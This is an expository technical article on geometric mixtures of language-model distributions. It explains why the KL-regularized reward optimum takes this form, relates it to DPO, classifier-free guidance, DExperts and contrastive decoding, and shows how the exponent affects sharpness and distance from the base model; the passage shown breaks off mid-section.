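# Products and geometric mixtures of language model distributions

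## How probabilities from several language models are combined

A geometric mixture combines two or more language models into one. For each possible output, it raises each model's probability to some power and multiplies the results, then rescales these products so that they sum to one over all outputs. Statisticians used this rule to merge experts' forecasts before language models existed. When a model is trained to maximize reward with a penalty for moving away from its starting point, the optimal distribution also has this form. Classifier-free guidance, which strengthens the effect of a prompt by comparing a model's predictions with and without it, uses the same form.

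The powers determine how such a mixture behaves. Some powers keep it close to the model it started from, and others put nearly all the probability on a few outputs, occasionally ones that had low probability under every original model. The main question about these mixtures is which powers have which effect.

### From scores to the probability of a text

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The vocabulary of the Llama 1 models has 32,000 tokens, according to *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026). Given the text so far, a model computes a score, called a logit, for each token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of all the results.

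probability of token v = e^(logit of v) / (sum of e^(logit of w) over all tokens w)

Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Large Language Models*, give an example with a toy vocabulary of four words that might follow "So long and thanks for". Softmax converts logits of 1.2, 0.9, 0.1 and −0.5 for "all", "the", "your" and "that" into probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08.

Adding the same number to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, because it multiplies the numerator and denominator of the fraction by the same factor. A logit is therefore the logarithm of a probability plus a constant shared by all tokens. Adding two models' logits therefore multiplies their probabilities, and multiplying a model's logits by a number raises its probabilities to that power. *A Fast and Effective Solution to the Problem of Look-ahead Bias* (2025) applies this to a method that adds a multiple of the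 difference between two models' logits to the logits of a third. The result is a product of all three models, one of them with a negative exponent.

Temperature, the setting that controls the randomness of a model's output, is the case with only one model. Dividing the logits by a temperature τ raises every probability to the power 1/τ before rescaling. At τ = 0.5, this squares the probabilities, which sharpens the distribution by moving probability toward outputs that were already likely under the model. In the textbook's example, "all" rises from 0.44 to 0.59 while "that" falls from 0.08 to 0.02.

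To produce a text, a program draws a token at random according to these probabilities, appends it and runs the model again on the longer text. The probability of the whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed given the tokens before it. If "all" has probability 0.44 and "the" then follows with probability 0.75, the pair "all the" has probability 0.33. A text of 100 tokens, each with probability one half, has a probability of roughly 1 in 10^30. Because these products get so small, researchers usually add the logarithms of the probabilities instead. Sums of natural logarithms are measured in nats.

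### One model or the other, or what both accept

Write p for the base model, the one that somebody wants to steer or fine-tune (many papers call it the reference model), and q for a second model. The obvious way to combine them is the arithmetic mixture, a weighted average:

(1−λ) · p(y) + λ · q(y)

Sampling from it amounts to picking one of the two models at random and letting that model produce the output. The geometric mixture averages the logarithms instead:

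p(y)^(1−λ) · q(y)^λ / Z

Here λ is the exponent on q, and Z is the sum of p^(1−λ) · q^λ over all possible outputs. Dividing by Z makes the probabilities sum to one.

Suppose p gives an event a probability of 1 in 100, q gives it 1 in a million, and the two models have equal weight (λ = 1/2). The arithmetic mixture gives the event a probability of just over 1 in 200. Half of the time it samples from p alone, so q's low probability hardly matters. The geometric mixture takes the square root of the product of the two probabilities, which is 1 in 10,000. Rescaling so that the probabilities of the event happening and not happening sum to 1 barely changes this. If q's probability falls to 1 in a billion, the arithmetic mixture stays at about 1 in 200, while the geometric mixture falls to about 1 in 316,000 before rescaling. If q gives the event zero probability, the geometric mixture does too.

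For a yes-or-no event, the geometric mixture averages the log odds of the forecasts. The log odds are the logarithm of the probability that the event happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. *No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses* (2022) gives the example of forecasts of 0.001 and 0.5, which combine with equal weights to about 0.03. Their plain average is about 0.25.

The arithmetic mixture is often described as an "or", because it produces what either model would produce, and the geometric mixture as an "and", because it produces only what both models allow. This is a good first approximation, but it leaves out the rescaling, which can make an outcome likely even though it is unlikely under both models, if they disagree about everything else. Suppose the event still has probability 1 in 100 under p and 1 in a million under q, and there are two other outcomes, A and B. The model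 p puts almost all of its remaining probability on A and one part in 10^12 on B, and q does the reverse. Before rescaling, the event scores 1 in 10,000, while A and B each score about 1 in a million. After rescaling, the event has a probability of 98%, because each model gives almost no probability to the other's most likely outcome.

The arithmetic mixture also has a weakness when applied one token at a time. It can select a token that is likely under one model but very unlikely under the other, and both models must then continue from that token. *Lossless Vocabulary Reduction for Auto-Regressive Language Models* (2025) describes this as a shift in distribution at the next sampling step.

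### Opinion pools and products of experts

Statisticians studied these rules as ways to combine human forecasts. *Combining Probability Distributions* (Genest and Zidek, 1986) surveys methods for merging several experts' numerical opinions into one and includes an annotated bibliography of the already large literature. In that literature, the arithmetic mixture is called the linear opinion pool and the geometric mixture is called the logarithmic opinion pool. The weights of a logarithmic pool are non-negative and sum to one (Pennock and Wellman, 2013, *Graphical Representations of Consensus Belief*).

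*Selecting weighting factors in logarithmic opinion pools* (Heskes, 1997) applied the idea to groups of trained neural networks and gave a method for choosing the weights from data. Heskes also identified the rule's best-known drawback, the veto, in which a single expert that assigns zero probability to an outcome makes the pool's probability for that outcome zero. Heskes considered this harmful only when the individual distributions are estimated carelessly.

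Earlier work had mostly looked for the best weights for existing experts. Hinton (1999), in *Products of Experts*, proposed training the experts together so that their product would fit the data. Each expert could then be a crude model that enforces one constraint. For sentences, one expert might enforce tense agreement and another number agreement between subject and verb. A sentence would need a decent probability under both. Hinton criticized arithmetic mixtures because averaging makes distributions vaguer, whereas a product can be much sharper than any of its factors.

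*Training Products of Experts by Minimizing Contrastive Divergence* (Hinton, 2002) explains the product through a sampling procedure. Each expert independently produces an output, and the outputs are discarded unless they are all the same. Repeating this until they agree gives a sample from the product distribution. The procedure is impractically slow for anything as long as a sentence, but it explains why the product is sharp, since an output survives only if every expert draws it in the same round.

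That picture applies to a product in which every exponent is 1, which is easy to confuse with an opinion pool. The two differ when a model is combined with an identical copy of itself. A pool with exponents of one half each returns the model's distribution unchanged. The product counts the same evidence twice and returns the square of the distribution, rescaled, which for the four-word example is exactly the distribution at temperature 0.5. Papers use the two names inconsistently. *Beyond Mixtures and Products for Ensemble Aggregation* (2026) uses "product of experts" for the equal-weight geometric mean, which is a pool in the older vocabulary. Here, a logarithmic opinion pool has non-negative exponents that sum to one, and a product of experts may have any exponents.

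### The exponent and its many letters

The geometric mixture of a base model p and a second model q is written p^(1−λ) · q^λ, leaving out the rescaling that makes the probabilities sum to 1. The mixture equals p at λ = 0 and q at λ = 1. Using a value of λ between 0 and 1 is called interpolation. Using a value above 1, which makes the exponent of p negative, is called extrapolation. The mixture can also be written as p · (q/p)^λ, which shows that λ amplifies or damps the ratio between the two models. The logarithm of this ratio, log(q/p), is called the log ratio.

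Extrapolation can produce probabilities far from those of either model. If the earlier example is reversed, so that the base model p gives the event a probability of 1 in a million and q gives it 1 in 100, then with λ = 2 the event's score is q²/p, or 100, and the alternative's is about 0.98. The mixture therefore gives the event a probability of 99%, although neither model gives it more than 1%. Interpolating between the same two models could never give the event more than 1% in this two-outcome case.

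Papers use different letters for the exponent. *A Fast and Effective Solution to the Problem of Look-ahead Bias* uses α, as does *PoEM* (2026), a method for combining several fine-tuned models. Sanchez, Fan and colleagues (2023) use γ in *Stay on topic with Classifier-Free Guidance*, and Dymetman (2026) uses λ in *Exponential families from a single KL identity*. Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino (2026) also use λ in *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP*, but for the penalty for departing from the base model, and they use α for the base model's exponent. They also drop the earlier requirements that the weights be nonnegative and sum to one.

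The output y may be a single token or a whole text. A sequence-level mixture multiplies the probabilities of complete texts and rescales once, while a token-level mixture rescales at every step and is the version a program can run in practice. The two generally give different distributions, and *PoEM* treats its token-by-token decoder as an approximation to the sequence-level mixture.

### Distance, reward and the price of leaving the base model

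To ask whether a mixture stays close to the base model, one needs a measure of distance. The usual choice is the KL divergence, short for Kullback–Leibler. For a new distribution π, which papers on reinforcement learning call the policy, it is the average of the log ratio between π and p over outputs that π produces:

KL(π‖p) = sum over y of π(y) · log( π(y) / p(y) )

The KL divergence between two distributions is zero when they are identical and positive otherwise. For instance, squaring the probabilities in the four-word distribution and rescaling them to sum to 1 gives a distribution 0.085 nats from the original. The divergences at each token add up over a text, so a policy that shifts the distribution at each of 100 tokens by that much ends up about 8.5 nats from the base model.

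The KL divergence depends on the order of the two distributions. From the original four-word distribution to the sharpened one, it is 0.11 nats, and the difference between the two directions can be much larger. If a policy π never produces texts that make up half of p's probability, and keeps the relative odds of the rest, then KL(π‖p) is log 2, or 0.69 nats, however long the texts are. The reverse divergence, KL(p‖π), is infinite because p produces texts to which π gives zero probability. KL(π‖p) therefore penalizes a policy severely for producing texts that are nearly impossible under the base model p, but only mildly for losing a large share of p's variety.

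Heskes derived the logarithmic pool by finding the distribution with the smallest weighted average of divergences to the models in the pool.

Entropy measures variety. It is the average of −log π(y) over outputs y drawn from π, and it is zero when one output has all the probability and largest when all outputs are equally likely. The four-word distribution has an entropy of 1.21 nats, where the maximum for four words is 1.39, and squaring the distribution lowers its entropy to 0.93.

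The last ingredient is reward, a number r(y) that says how good an output is. It can come from a check, as when Wang and colleagues give 1 for a right answer to a school mathematics problem and 0 for a wrong one, or from a model that has learned to predict which of two answers people prefer. The KL-regularized objective puts reward and distance together:

average of r(y) over outputs from π − β · KL(π‖p)

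The number β is the penalty for each nat of KL divergence from the base model. If half of the base model's answers are right, a policy that drops all the wrong ones raises average reward from 0.5 to 1 and incurs a penalty of 0.69β, so it scores higher than the base model whenever β is below about 0.72. Another policy may score higher still, and the best policy is a geometric mixture of the base model and a distribution built from the reward.

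### Proofs, exact cases and experiments

Claims about these mixtures rest on different kinds of evidence. A proof shows what holds for every p and q that meet its conditions, but it covers only the exact mixture. A program that rescales at every token, or a training run that stops early, produces a different distribution. An exact calculation on a few outcomes, as in the 98% example, can refute a general claim with one counterexample, and anyone can check the arithmetic, but it doesn't show how often such cases occur with real models.

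In a controlled decoding experiment, researchers keep the trained models fixed and vary only the exponent, so any systematic change in the output comes from the exponent. The finding holds for the models, prompts and scoring method used. Training experiments instead vary β or the amount of training. They are closer to how developers build models but harder to interpret, because a policy may end up far from the optimum simply because training did not find it.

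Documentation for deployed products shows that people have used such mixtures, but not how much the mixtures changed the outputs. NovelAI, a commercial story generator, has described a classifier-free guidance setting in which the user enters an opposing text and a scale magnifies the difference between the two predictions. The company warned that the scale behaves unpredictably across uses, and that changing the context size or output length can make a good value useless. In *CFG*, a page of the manual for the chat program SillyTavern, kingbri lists NovelAI among three services and programs that support the method, and cautions that it takes extra memory because the model has to process more than one prompt. NovelAI later deprecated the setting with its Erato release, according to the unofficial guide *Generation Settings & Presets*.

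## Why the KL-regularized optimum is a geometric mixture

The policy that maximizes average reward minus β · KL(π‖p) has an exact formula. It multiplies the base model's probability for each text by e raised to the power of the text's reward divided by β, and rescales:

π*(y) = p(y) · e^(r(y)/β) / Z

Here Z is the sum of p(y) · e^(r(y)/β) over all texts. If one text's reward is one point higher than another's, its odds against the other are multiplied by e^(1/β). The reward therefore changes the distribution sharply when β is small and barely when β is large.

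### Deriving the formula

Both parts of the objective are averages over outputs from π, so they combine into one average:

J(π) = average over π of [ r(y) − β · log( π(y) / p(y) ) ]

Dividing by −β turns the maximization into a minimization. Since r/β is the logarithm of e^(r/β), it can move inside the other logarithm:

−J(π)/β = average over π of log( π(y) / ( p(y) · e^(r(y)/β) ) )

This is almost a KL divergence. The only obstacle is that the denominators sum to Z and not to 1. But each denominator equals Z · π*(y), and log Z is the same for every text, so it comes out of the average:

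J(π) = β · log Z − β · KL(π‖π*)

The first term does not depend on π. The second is zero when π equals π* and negative otherwise. So π* is the unique optimum, with a score of β · log Z, and every other policy scores lower by β times its KL divergence from π*.

The model from earlier gets half its answers right. With a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and β set to 0.5, the factor e^(r/β) is 7.39 for right answers and 1 for wrong ones, so the optimum is right 88% of the time. The optimum scores 0.717 on the KL-regularized objective, compared with 0.5 for the base model and 0.653 for the policy that drops every wrong answer. Each policy's shortfall equals β times its KL divergence from the optimum, which is 0.434 nats for the base model and 0.127 nats for the other policy.

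*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) does the derivation separately for each prompt, so every prompt has its own Z. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) applies the same proof to AI agents, where y is the whole sequence of states an agent passes through. Tan and Hong (2025) point out in *A Theoretical Lens for RL-Tuned Language Models via Energy-Based Models* that the formula follows from the objective, whatever the training algorithm.

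The formula requires the base model's average of e^(r/β), which is Z, to be finite, as Dymetman states. Z is always finite if the reward has an upper limit or there are finitely many texts, but it can be infinite otherwise. For example, if a model stops after each token with probability one half and the reward is one point per token, Z is infinite whenever β is about 1.44 or less. No best policy exists in that case, because for every policy there is a better one that writes longer texts. A maximum length makes Z finite, but still impractical to compute. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 10^450 texts of 100 tokens, so developers train a policy toward π* instead of calculating it.

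### Control theory had the formula first

Control theorists derived this kind of optimum before anyone applied it to language models. In *Linearly-solvable Markov decision problems*, Todorov considered a controller that changes the transition probabilities of a random process and is penalized by the KL divergence between the new probabilities and the old ones. With this penalty, the best controls have an explicit formula in terms of the optimal value function, which gives the best total result achievable from each state.

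Todorov's 2014 lecture slides, *Linearly-Solvable Stochastic Optimal Control Problems*, use the term "passive dynamics" for how the process behaves without a controller. The controller may not use any transition that has zero probability under those dynamics. For a language model, the state is the text so far and the passive dynamics are the base model's next-token probabilities. The same restriction holds because π* is p times a finite factor, so any text with zero probability under the base model also has zero probability under π*.

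In *A linear theory for control of non-linear stochastic systems*, Kappen found a related result for noisy physical systems and connected it to free energy, a quantity from statistical physics that corresponds to −log Z. According to *Advancing Frontiers of Path Integral Theory for Stochastic Optimal Control* (2025), Theodorou and Todorov linked Kappen's problem to KL control in 2012.

A third line of work started from entropy. In *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey extended maximum-entropy modeling to settings where information arrives step by step. Dymetman credits Ziebart with the version of the formula for a uniform base distribution. With k possible outputs, the policy's KL divergence from a uniform base is log k minus the policy's entropy, so penalizing the divergence rewards higher entropy. According to Dymetman, researchers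 who fine-tune language models largely rediscovered all this independently.

### The optimum as a Bayesian update

Bayes' rule multiplies a prior probability by the likelihood of the evidence and rescales the result. The formula for π* does the same, with p as the prior and e^(r/β) as the likelihood. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) argue in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* that this is the right way to understand the penalty. On their account, training is variational inference, a search among the distributions a model can represent for one close to the posterior.

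If e^(r/β) is never above 1, it can be treated as a probability, and π* is the distribution of base-model texts that survive a filter which keeps each text with that probability. For example, if β is 1 and the reward is the logarithm of the probability a classifier assigns to a text being inoffensive, the filter keeps each text with the probability the classifier assigns. Any reward with an upper limit can be treated this way, since subtracting the maximum from every reward changes Z but not π*. In the example where half the answers are right, the filter keeps all the right answers and 13.5% of the wrong ones, so 88% of the surviving answers are right.

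Korbak and colleagues use this reading to explain what goes wrong without a penalty. The policy with the highest average reward puts all its probability on the highest-scoring text, or on several if they tie. They call this distribution collapse and stress that it would happen even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly. When several texts tie, the unpenalized objective doesn't determine how to divide the probability among them, so a policy that always gives the same right answer does as well as one that gives many. Even a small penalty determines the division. As β approaches zero, π* approaches the base model restricted to the top-scoring texts, with their relative probabilities unchanged.

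The Bayesian reading also separates two failures: choosing a reward that leads to the wrong target, and training a policy that doesn't reach a good target. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that their account leaves some things open, such as the finding by Bai and colleagues that average reward grows roughly with the square root of the KL divergence during training. The formula predicts this close to the base model. If σ² is the variance of the reward under p and β is large, average reward rises by about σ²/β at a divergence of about σ²/(2β²), so the gain is about σ times the square root of twice the divergence. This doesn't explain why the pattern should persist far from the base model.

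Paul Christiano, who helped pioneer training from human feedback, broadly agreed with this perspective but disagreed about the value of keeping a spread of outputs. He thought one should often aim for a policy with zero entropy, which always gives the output that looks best. If a user wants ten different attempts at a problem, the reward should reflect that, for instance by rewarding a solution that works given that the earlier attempts failed. Christiano saw closeness to the original distribution as more of a hack, useful mainly for maintaining exploration and preventing the policy from changing faster than the reward model can keep up.

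Korbak and colleagues offer two reasons to care about the whole distribution even when a user needs only one answer. The distribution lets people measure the model's uncertainty, and the single most probable output is often poor, in translation for example. The second reason doesn't address Christiano's point, which was about the output with the highest reward, and that need not be the most probable one. A stronger reply is that rewards contain errors. A zero-entropy policy always produces the highest-scoring text, which may be the one whose reward is most overestimated. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) adds that people may want a fine-tuned model to produce a particular conditional distribution, in which case maximizing reward without limit would defeat the purpose. The formula is compatible with either view, since when one text has the highest reward, the optimum approaches a zero-entropy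 policy as β goes to zero, but it doesn't determine how much weight p deserves.

### Whether the reward is itself a second model

The optimum is a product of two models, p with exponent 1 and a distribution proportional to e^r with exponent 1/β, provided that the sum of e^r(y) over all texts is finite. This always holds if texts have a maximum length, but without one the sum is infinite even when every reward is between 0 and 1, because infinitely many texts each contribute at least 1. The optimum still exists in that case, because p gives long texts so little probability that Z stays finite.

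Even where e^r does define a distribution, it can put almost all of its probability on gibberish. With a reward of 1 for right answers and 0 for wrong ones, it is nearly uniform over all possible strings of tokens. A right answer is only 2.7 times as likely as a given string of random characters, so the information about what text looks like has to come from p.

A better choice for the second model is a policy already trained on the reward. Such a policy is a proper distribution over texts, and we can sample from it. To use it, we have to recover the reward from the policy.

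### Recovering the reward from two models

Taking the logarithm of the formula for π* and solving for r gives

r(y) = β · log( π*(y) / p(y) ) + β · log Z

The reward is β times the log ratio of the optimal policy to the base model, plus a constant that is the same for every answer to a given prompt. In the running example, β times the log ratio is 0.283 for right answers and −0.717 for wrong ones. Adding the constant, 0.717, recovers the original rewards of 1 and 0.

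Direct preference optimization (DPO), the training method of Rafailov and colleagues, uses this inversion. It trains on pairs of answers labeled with the one people preferred. The method assumes the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that people prefer answer 1 to answer 2 is 1/(1 + e^−(r₁−r₂)), where r₁ and r₂ are the answers' rewards. Only the difference between the rewards matters, so the constant containing the unknown Z cancels. This leaves a formula for human preferences in terms of two language models, and DPO adjusts one of them until the formula fits the data, without needing a separate reward model.

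Rafailov and colleagues also prove that, as long as p gives every answer some probability, each reward has exactly one policy whose log ratio reproduces it up to a constant for each prompt. Because that constant is lost, the log ratio can rank two answers to the same prompt, but it doesn't show whether the answers to one prompt are better than the answers to another.

The inversion works for any second model q, so every model is the optimum for some reward, even if nobody trained it on one. If the reward r is β · log(q/p), then p · e^(r/β) = p · q/p = q. For example, q may be the base model with an extra instruction in its prompt. *EXACT* (Yu, Xing and Xue, 2026) treats such a prompt change as an implicit reward. It looks for short descriptions, such as "Concise" or "Formal", that raise the probability of the answers a user preferred relative to those the user rejected. It then adds those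 descriptions to the prompt when the user asks something similar.

Stephan, Khazatsky and colleagues (2024), in *RLVF*, obtain a log ratio from training data instead. They start from a piece of feedback on a model's behavior and create pairs of answers, one from the original model and one from the same model after a prompt to revise its answer in line with the feedback. The data always label the revised answer as the better one. Stephan and colleagues show that such pairs fit the Bradley–Terry model exactly, with the log ratio of the two sources as the reward. If p is the original model and q the model with the revision prompt, the optimum for this reward is

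π*(y) ∝ p(y)^(1−1/β) · q(y)^(1/β)

where ∝ means "equal after rescaling". This is the two-model mixture with λ = 1/β. At β = 2 it is the equal-weight geometric mean, at β = 1 it is q, and below 1 it extrapolates past q. Rafailov and colleagues used β = 0.1 as their default, which on data like these would mean exponents of 10 and −9.

### One aligned model gives the optimum for every penalty

Suppose q is the optimal policy for a penalty β₀, and a developer wants the optimum for the same reward with a different penalty β. The inversion gives e^(r/β₀) = Z₀ · q/p, where Z₀ is the constant for the first penalty. The new optimum needs the factor e^(r/β), which is e^(r/β₀) raised to the power β₀/β. Writing λ for β₀/β and substituting,

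p · e^(r/β) = p · (Z₀ · q/p)^λ = Z₀^λ · p^(1−λ) · q^λ

The factor Z₀^λ is the same for every text, so it cancels in the rescaling. The new optimum is therefore the geometric mixture of p and q with exponent λ. The reward no longer appears in the formula, so the developer needs only the two models.

Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024) proved this result in *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models*. For a model trained with penalty β₀, the exponent λ corresponds to a penalty of β₀/λ. At λ = 0 the penalty is infinite and the mixture is the base model. Interpolation (0 < λ < 1) corresponds to a stronger penalty than the one used in training, and extrapolation (λ > 1) to a weaker one. If β₀ = 0.1, for example, λ = 0.5 gives a penalty of 0.2 and λ = 10 gives a penalty of 0.01.

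The running example confirms the arithmetic. The policy for β₀ = 0.5 is right 88% of the time, so the odds in favor of a right answer are 7.39 to 1. Because the base model's odds are even, the mixture at λ = 2 squares the policy's odds, giving 54.6 to 1, or a 98% chance of a right answer. The original formula gives the same result for β = 0.25.

The result extends to several rewards. Liu and colleagues take a weighted sum of rewards, with a policy trained separately on each at the same β. The optimum is a normalized product in which each policy's exponent is its reward's weight and the base model's exponent is 1 minus the sum of the weights. With two policies, such as one for helpfulness and one for harmlessness, weights of one half each give the base model an exponent of zero, so the optimum is the normalized geometric mean of the two policies. With weights of 1 each, the base model's exponent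 is −1, so the product of the policies is divided by the base model to avoid double-counting what both inherited from it.

Liu and colleagues built a decoding method on this theorem. The method mixes the models' logits at each token, which only approximates the mixture over whole texts.

### Other methods in the same form

Several methods that involve no reward, including classifier-free guidance, also multiply powers of model probabilities. DExperts starts with a base model's log probabilities and adds the log ratio between an expert trained on desirable text and an anti-expert trained on undesirable text. A simpler version uses the base model as the expert. Contrastive decoding divides a large model's probabilities by a small model's.

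| Method | Models | Exponents | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL-regularized optimum | base model, aligned policy | 1−λ, λ | 1 |
| Optimum for two rewards | base model, policy 1, policy 2 | 1−λ₁−λ₂, λ₁, λ₂ | 1 |
| Classifier-free guidance | with prompt, without prompt | γ, 1−γ | 1 |
| DExperts | base model, expert, anti-expert | 1, α, −α | 1 |
| DExperts with anti-expert only | base model, anti-expert | 1+α, −α | 1 |
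| Contrastive decoding | large model, small model | 1, −1 | 0 |
| Temperature | one model | 1/τ | 1/τ |
| Product of two experts | expert 1, expert 2 | 1, 1 | 2 |

Unlike the other methods, contrastive decoding also applies a plausibility mask, which removes every token that is too unlikely under the large model compared with that model's most likely token. It then searches for the highest-scoring continuation instead of sampling one. In terms of the KL-regularized objective, it maximizes a log-ratio reward with β = 0 and uses the mask in place of the KL penalty.

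The same mixture can also be the optimum for more than one choice of base model and β. If the reward is the log ratio between the prompted and unprompted models, guidance at γ = 1.5 gives the best policy both when the base is the unprompted model and β is 1/1.5, or about 0.67, and when the base is the prompted model and β is 2. The exponents alone therefore don't determine which model is the base, and how far guidance moves a model depends on which one is chosen.

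### Why the sum of the exponents matters

If all the models in a mixture are the same model p, the mixture is p raised to the sum of the exponents, then rescaled. A sum of 1 gives p, and a sum of 2 gives p at temperature 0.5, as in the earlier example of a model multiplied by its own copy. A sum of 0 gives every output the same probability. The four words that could follow "So long and thanks for" would each have a probability of 0.25, and over a whole vocabulary, nonsense tokens would be as likely as sensible ones. This is one reason contrastive decoding needs its mask.

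If all the models assign the same odds between two outputs, the mixture's odds are those odds raised to the power of the sum of the exponents, even if the models disagree about other outputs. In guidance and DExperts the exponents sum to 1, so when every model gives one word ten times the probability of another, the ratio stays at ten whatever γ or α is. These methods therefore change relative probabilities only where their models disagree. With a sum of 2 the ratio would be 100, and with a sum of 0 it would be 1.

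If the exponents of a geometric mixture have a positive sum S, the mixture is equivalent to dividing each exponent by S, so that they sum to 1, and then applying a temperature of 1/S. A method whose exponents don't sum to 1 therefore changes the temperature as well as combining models, and comparisons with a method whose exponents sum to 1 should account for this change in temperature.

In the formula with e^r in place of a second model, the exponents are 1 and 1/β, which sum to more than 1. If the reward is the base model's own log-probability, the optimum is proportional to p^(1+1/β), which is the base model at a lower temperature (0.5 when β = 1). This reward therefore only sharpens the base model's distribution, at least at the exact optimum.

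### Rewards that nobody chose

Every model is the optimum for some reward, so describing a mixture as reward maximization is always formally correct, but the description's usefulness depends on the reward. When a developer trains q on human preferences, the log ratio is an imperfect measure of what people wanted. If q and p instead differ in their prompts or sizes, the log ratio is still formally a reward, but not one that anybody chose.

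Stephan and colleagues show that, given one text from p and one from q, the log ratios yield the probability that a particular one came from q. Such a reward is high when a text is typical of q and untypical of p, which can have little to do with quality. For example, a prompted model's answer that repeats the prompt's wording may have a very high log ratio, because a model without the prompt would rarely produce it.

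Small denominators also cause problems when the reward is the log ratio of a large model's probability to a small model's. Suppose the large model gives one token a probability of 0.9 and another a probability of one in a million, while the small model gives them 0.3 and one in a billion. The probability ratio is 3 for the first token and 1,000 for the second, so the reward is higher for the second. Most designed rewards have an upper limit, but the log ratio grows without bound as the small model's probability approaches zero.

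One can check a log ratio against what people want, as Yu and colleagues do when they select descriptions that account well for a user's past choices. But this check covers only the texts in the preference data, and extrapolation tends to favor texts on which the two models differ more than they do on ordinary texts.

### Trained policies that fall short of the optimum

The theorem of Liu and colleagues assumes that q is exactly optimal, but real policies aren't. Rafailov and colleagues provide evidence of this from an experiment with a known reward. They trained GPT-2 Large to continue film reviews in a positive tone, with a sentiment classifier as the reward, and tracked average reward and KL divergence across 22 training runs of several methods. DPO achieved more reward at every divergence than proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, even when PPO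 had access to the true reward. No policy can achieve more reward than the optimal policy for a given β at the same divergence, because it would then score higher on the regularized objective, so the PPO runs cannot have reached the optimum.

The derivation also shows that training is likely to tolerate a policy with less variety than π*, because the loss, β · KL(π‖π*), penalizes missing variety only mildly. At β = 0.1, a policy that drops outputs that hold half of π*'s probability and keeps the proportions of the rest loses only 0.07 points of reward, which could easily go unnoticed. Lambert, in *Lecture 10*, contrasts this with supervised fine-tuning, which minimizes the divergence in the other direction and heavily penalizes a model for missing anything in its training data. Korbak and colleagues point to a method that uses that other direction to fine-tune a model toward a similar target,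 with results comparable to those of reinforcement learning.

Developers also often stop training early, and *Conditioning Predictive Models* notes that an explicit penalty often changes little compared with stopping at a chosen divergence. The two are identical in the idealized case where a model can represent any distribution and training follows the natural gradient of the reward without a penalty. The policy after time t is then proportional to p · e^(t·r), which is the optimum for β = 1/t. Tan and Hong use this path to analyze rewards for right answers, where the distance to the optimum depends only on the accuracies of the current policy and the optimum. Real networks and optimizers follow the path only loosely.

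Some developers have recently dropped the KL penalty. Lambert's examples from agentic training are GLM-5, the Kimi models from K2 to K3, and TMax, a recipe for training agents that work in a computer terminal. In TMax, a small penalty made collapses less severe but lowered the reward, so the final recipe set β to zero. Models trained without the penalty have no β₀ to rescale. A developer can still mix the final model with its base, and the mixture is still the optimum when the reward is the log ratio between them, but the theorem no longer connects the mixture to the reward used in training.

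The exponent λ also changes the size of any errors left by training. Suppose q gives some text three times the probability it should have relative to other texts. The mixture contains q^λ, so the error becomes a factor of 3^λ, which is about 1.7 at λ = 0.5 and about 59,000 at λ = 10.

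## How the exponent sets sharpness and distance from the base model

With s standing for the log ratio log(q/p), the mixture of p and q becomes

π_λ(y) = p(y) · e^(λ·s(y)) / Z(λ)

This has the same form as the KL-regularized optimum, with s as the reward and 1/λ as the penalty coefficient. Each increase of 1 in λ multiplies the odds between two outputs by the same factor, e raised to the difference between their log ratios.

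### An example with one rare outcome

Suppose there are three possible outputs. The base model p gives them probabilities of 0.70, 0.29 and 0.01, and q gives them 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20. The log ratios log(q/p) are −0.34, 0.03 and 3.00, so raising λ by 1 multiplies the odds of the third output against the first by 28. Those odds are 1 to 70 under p (λ = 0), 2 to 5 under q (λ = 1) and about 11 to 1 at λ = 2.

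| λ | First output | Second output | Third output | KL to p (nats) | Entropy (nats) | Variance of s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70.0% | 29.0% | 1.0% | 0 | 0.65 | 0.13 |
| 0.5 | 63.5% | 31.7% | 4.8% | 0.04 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 50.0% | 30.0% | 20.0% | 0.44 | 1.03 | 1.66 |
| 1.5 | 26.1% | 18.8% | 55.1% | 1.87 | 0.99 | 2.51 |
| 2 | 7.7% | 6.6% | 85.7% | 3.55 | 0.51 | 1.23 |
| 3 | 0.3% | 0.4% | 99.3% | 4.53 | 0.05 | 0.07 |

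The third output is the least likely under both models, yet it has 86% of the probability at λ = 2. As λ grows without limit, all of the probability moves to the output with the highest log ratio, even if that output is unlikely under both models. Lowering the temperature instead favors the output that already has the highest probability under a model.

The mixture can also move further from the base model without getting sharper. The KL divergence from p keeps rising down the table, but the entropy rises and then falls. At λ = 1 the mixture is flatter than the base model, and at λ = 2 it is sharper than either p or q.

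### The variance formula

The log ratio of the mixture to the base model is λ·s − log Z. Averaging it over outputs from the mixture gives the divergence, which Dymetman obtains from a more general identity:

KL(π_λ‖p) = λ·μ − log Z

Here μ is the average of s under π_λ. When λ changes, log Z changes at rate μ, and μ changes at a rate equal to the variance of s under π_λ. The product rule then gives μ + λ·Var(s) − μ, so

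rate of change of KL(π_λ‖p) = λ · Var(s)

Variance is never negative, so the divergence never falls as λ grows from 0. It rises unless s is the same for every output, which happens only if p and q are identical. Interpolation therefore never takes the mixture farther from p than q is.

The divergence's rate of increase is zero at λ = 0, so for small λ the divergence is about λ²/2 times the variance of s under the base model. Small exponents therefore keep the distribution very close to the base model. In the example, λ = 0.1 gives a divergence of 0.0008 nats.

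The quadratic formula soon becomes inaccurate as λ increases, because the variance changes with λ. Using the base model's variance of 0.13, the formula gives a divergence of 0.016 nats at λ = 0.5 and 0.066 nats at λ = 1, but the true values are 0.042 and 0.44. Most of the gap comes from the rare third output. As its probability grows, so does the variance, which peaks near λ = 1.5, where that output has about half the probability. Raising λ from 0 to 0.5 adds 0.04 nats of divergence, while raising it from 1 to 1.5 adds 1.43.

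This makes it risky to predict the effect of a large exponent from samples of the base model. The third output contributes 78% of the variance under p, although its probability is only 1%. A sample of 100 outputs has a 37% chance of not including it, and the estimated variance is then about 0.03 instead of 0.13.

### Interpolation and extrapolation

For any policy π, the weighted sum of its divergences from the two models equals its divergence from the mixture plus a constant:

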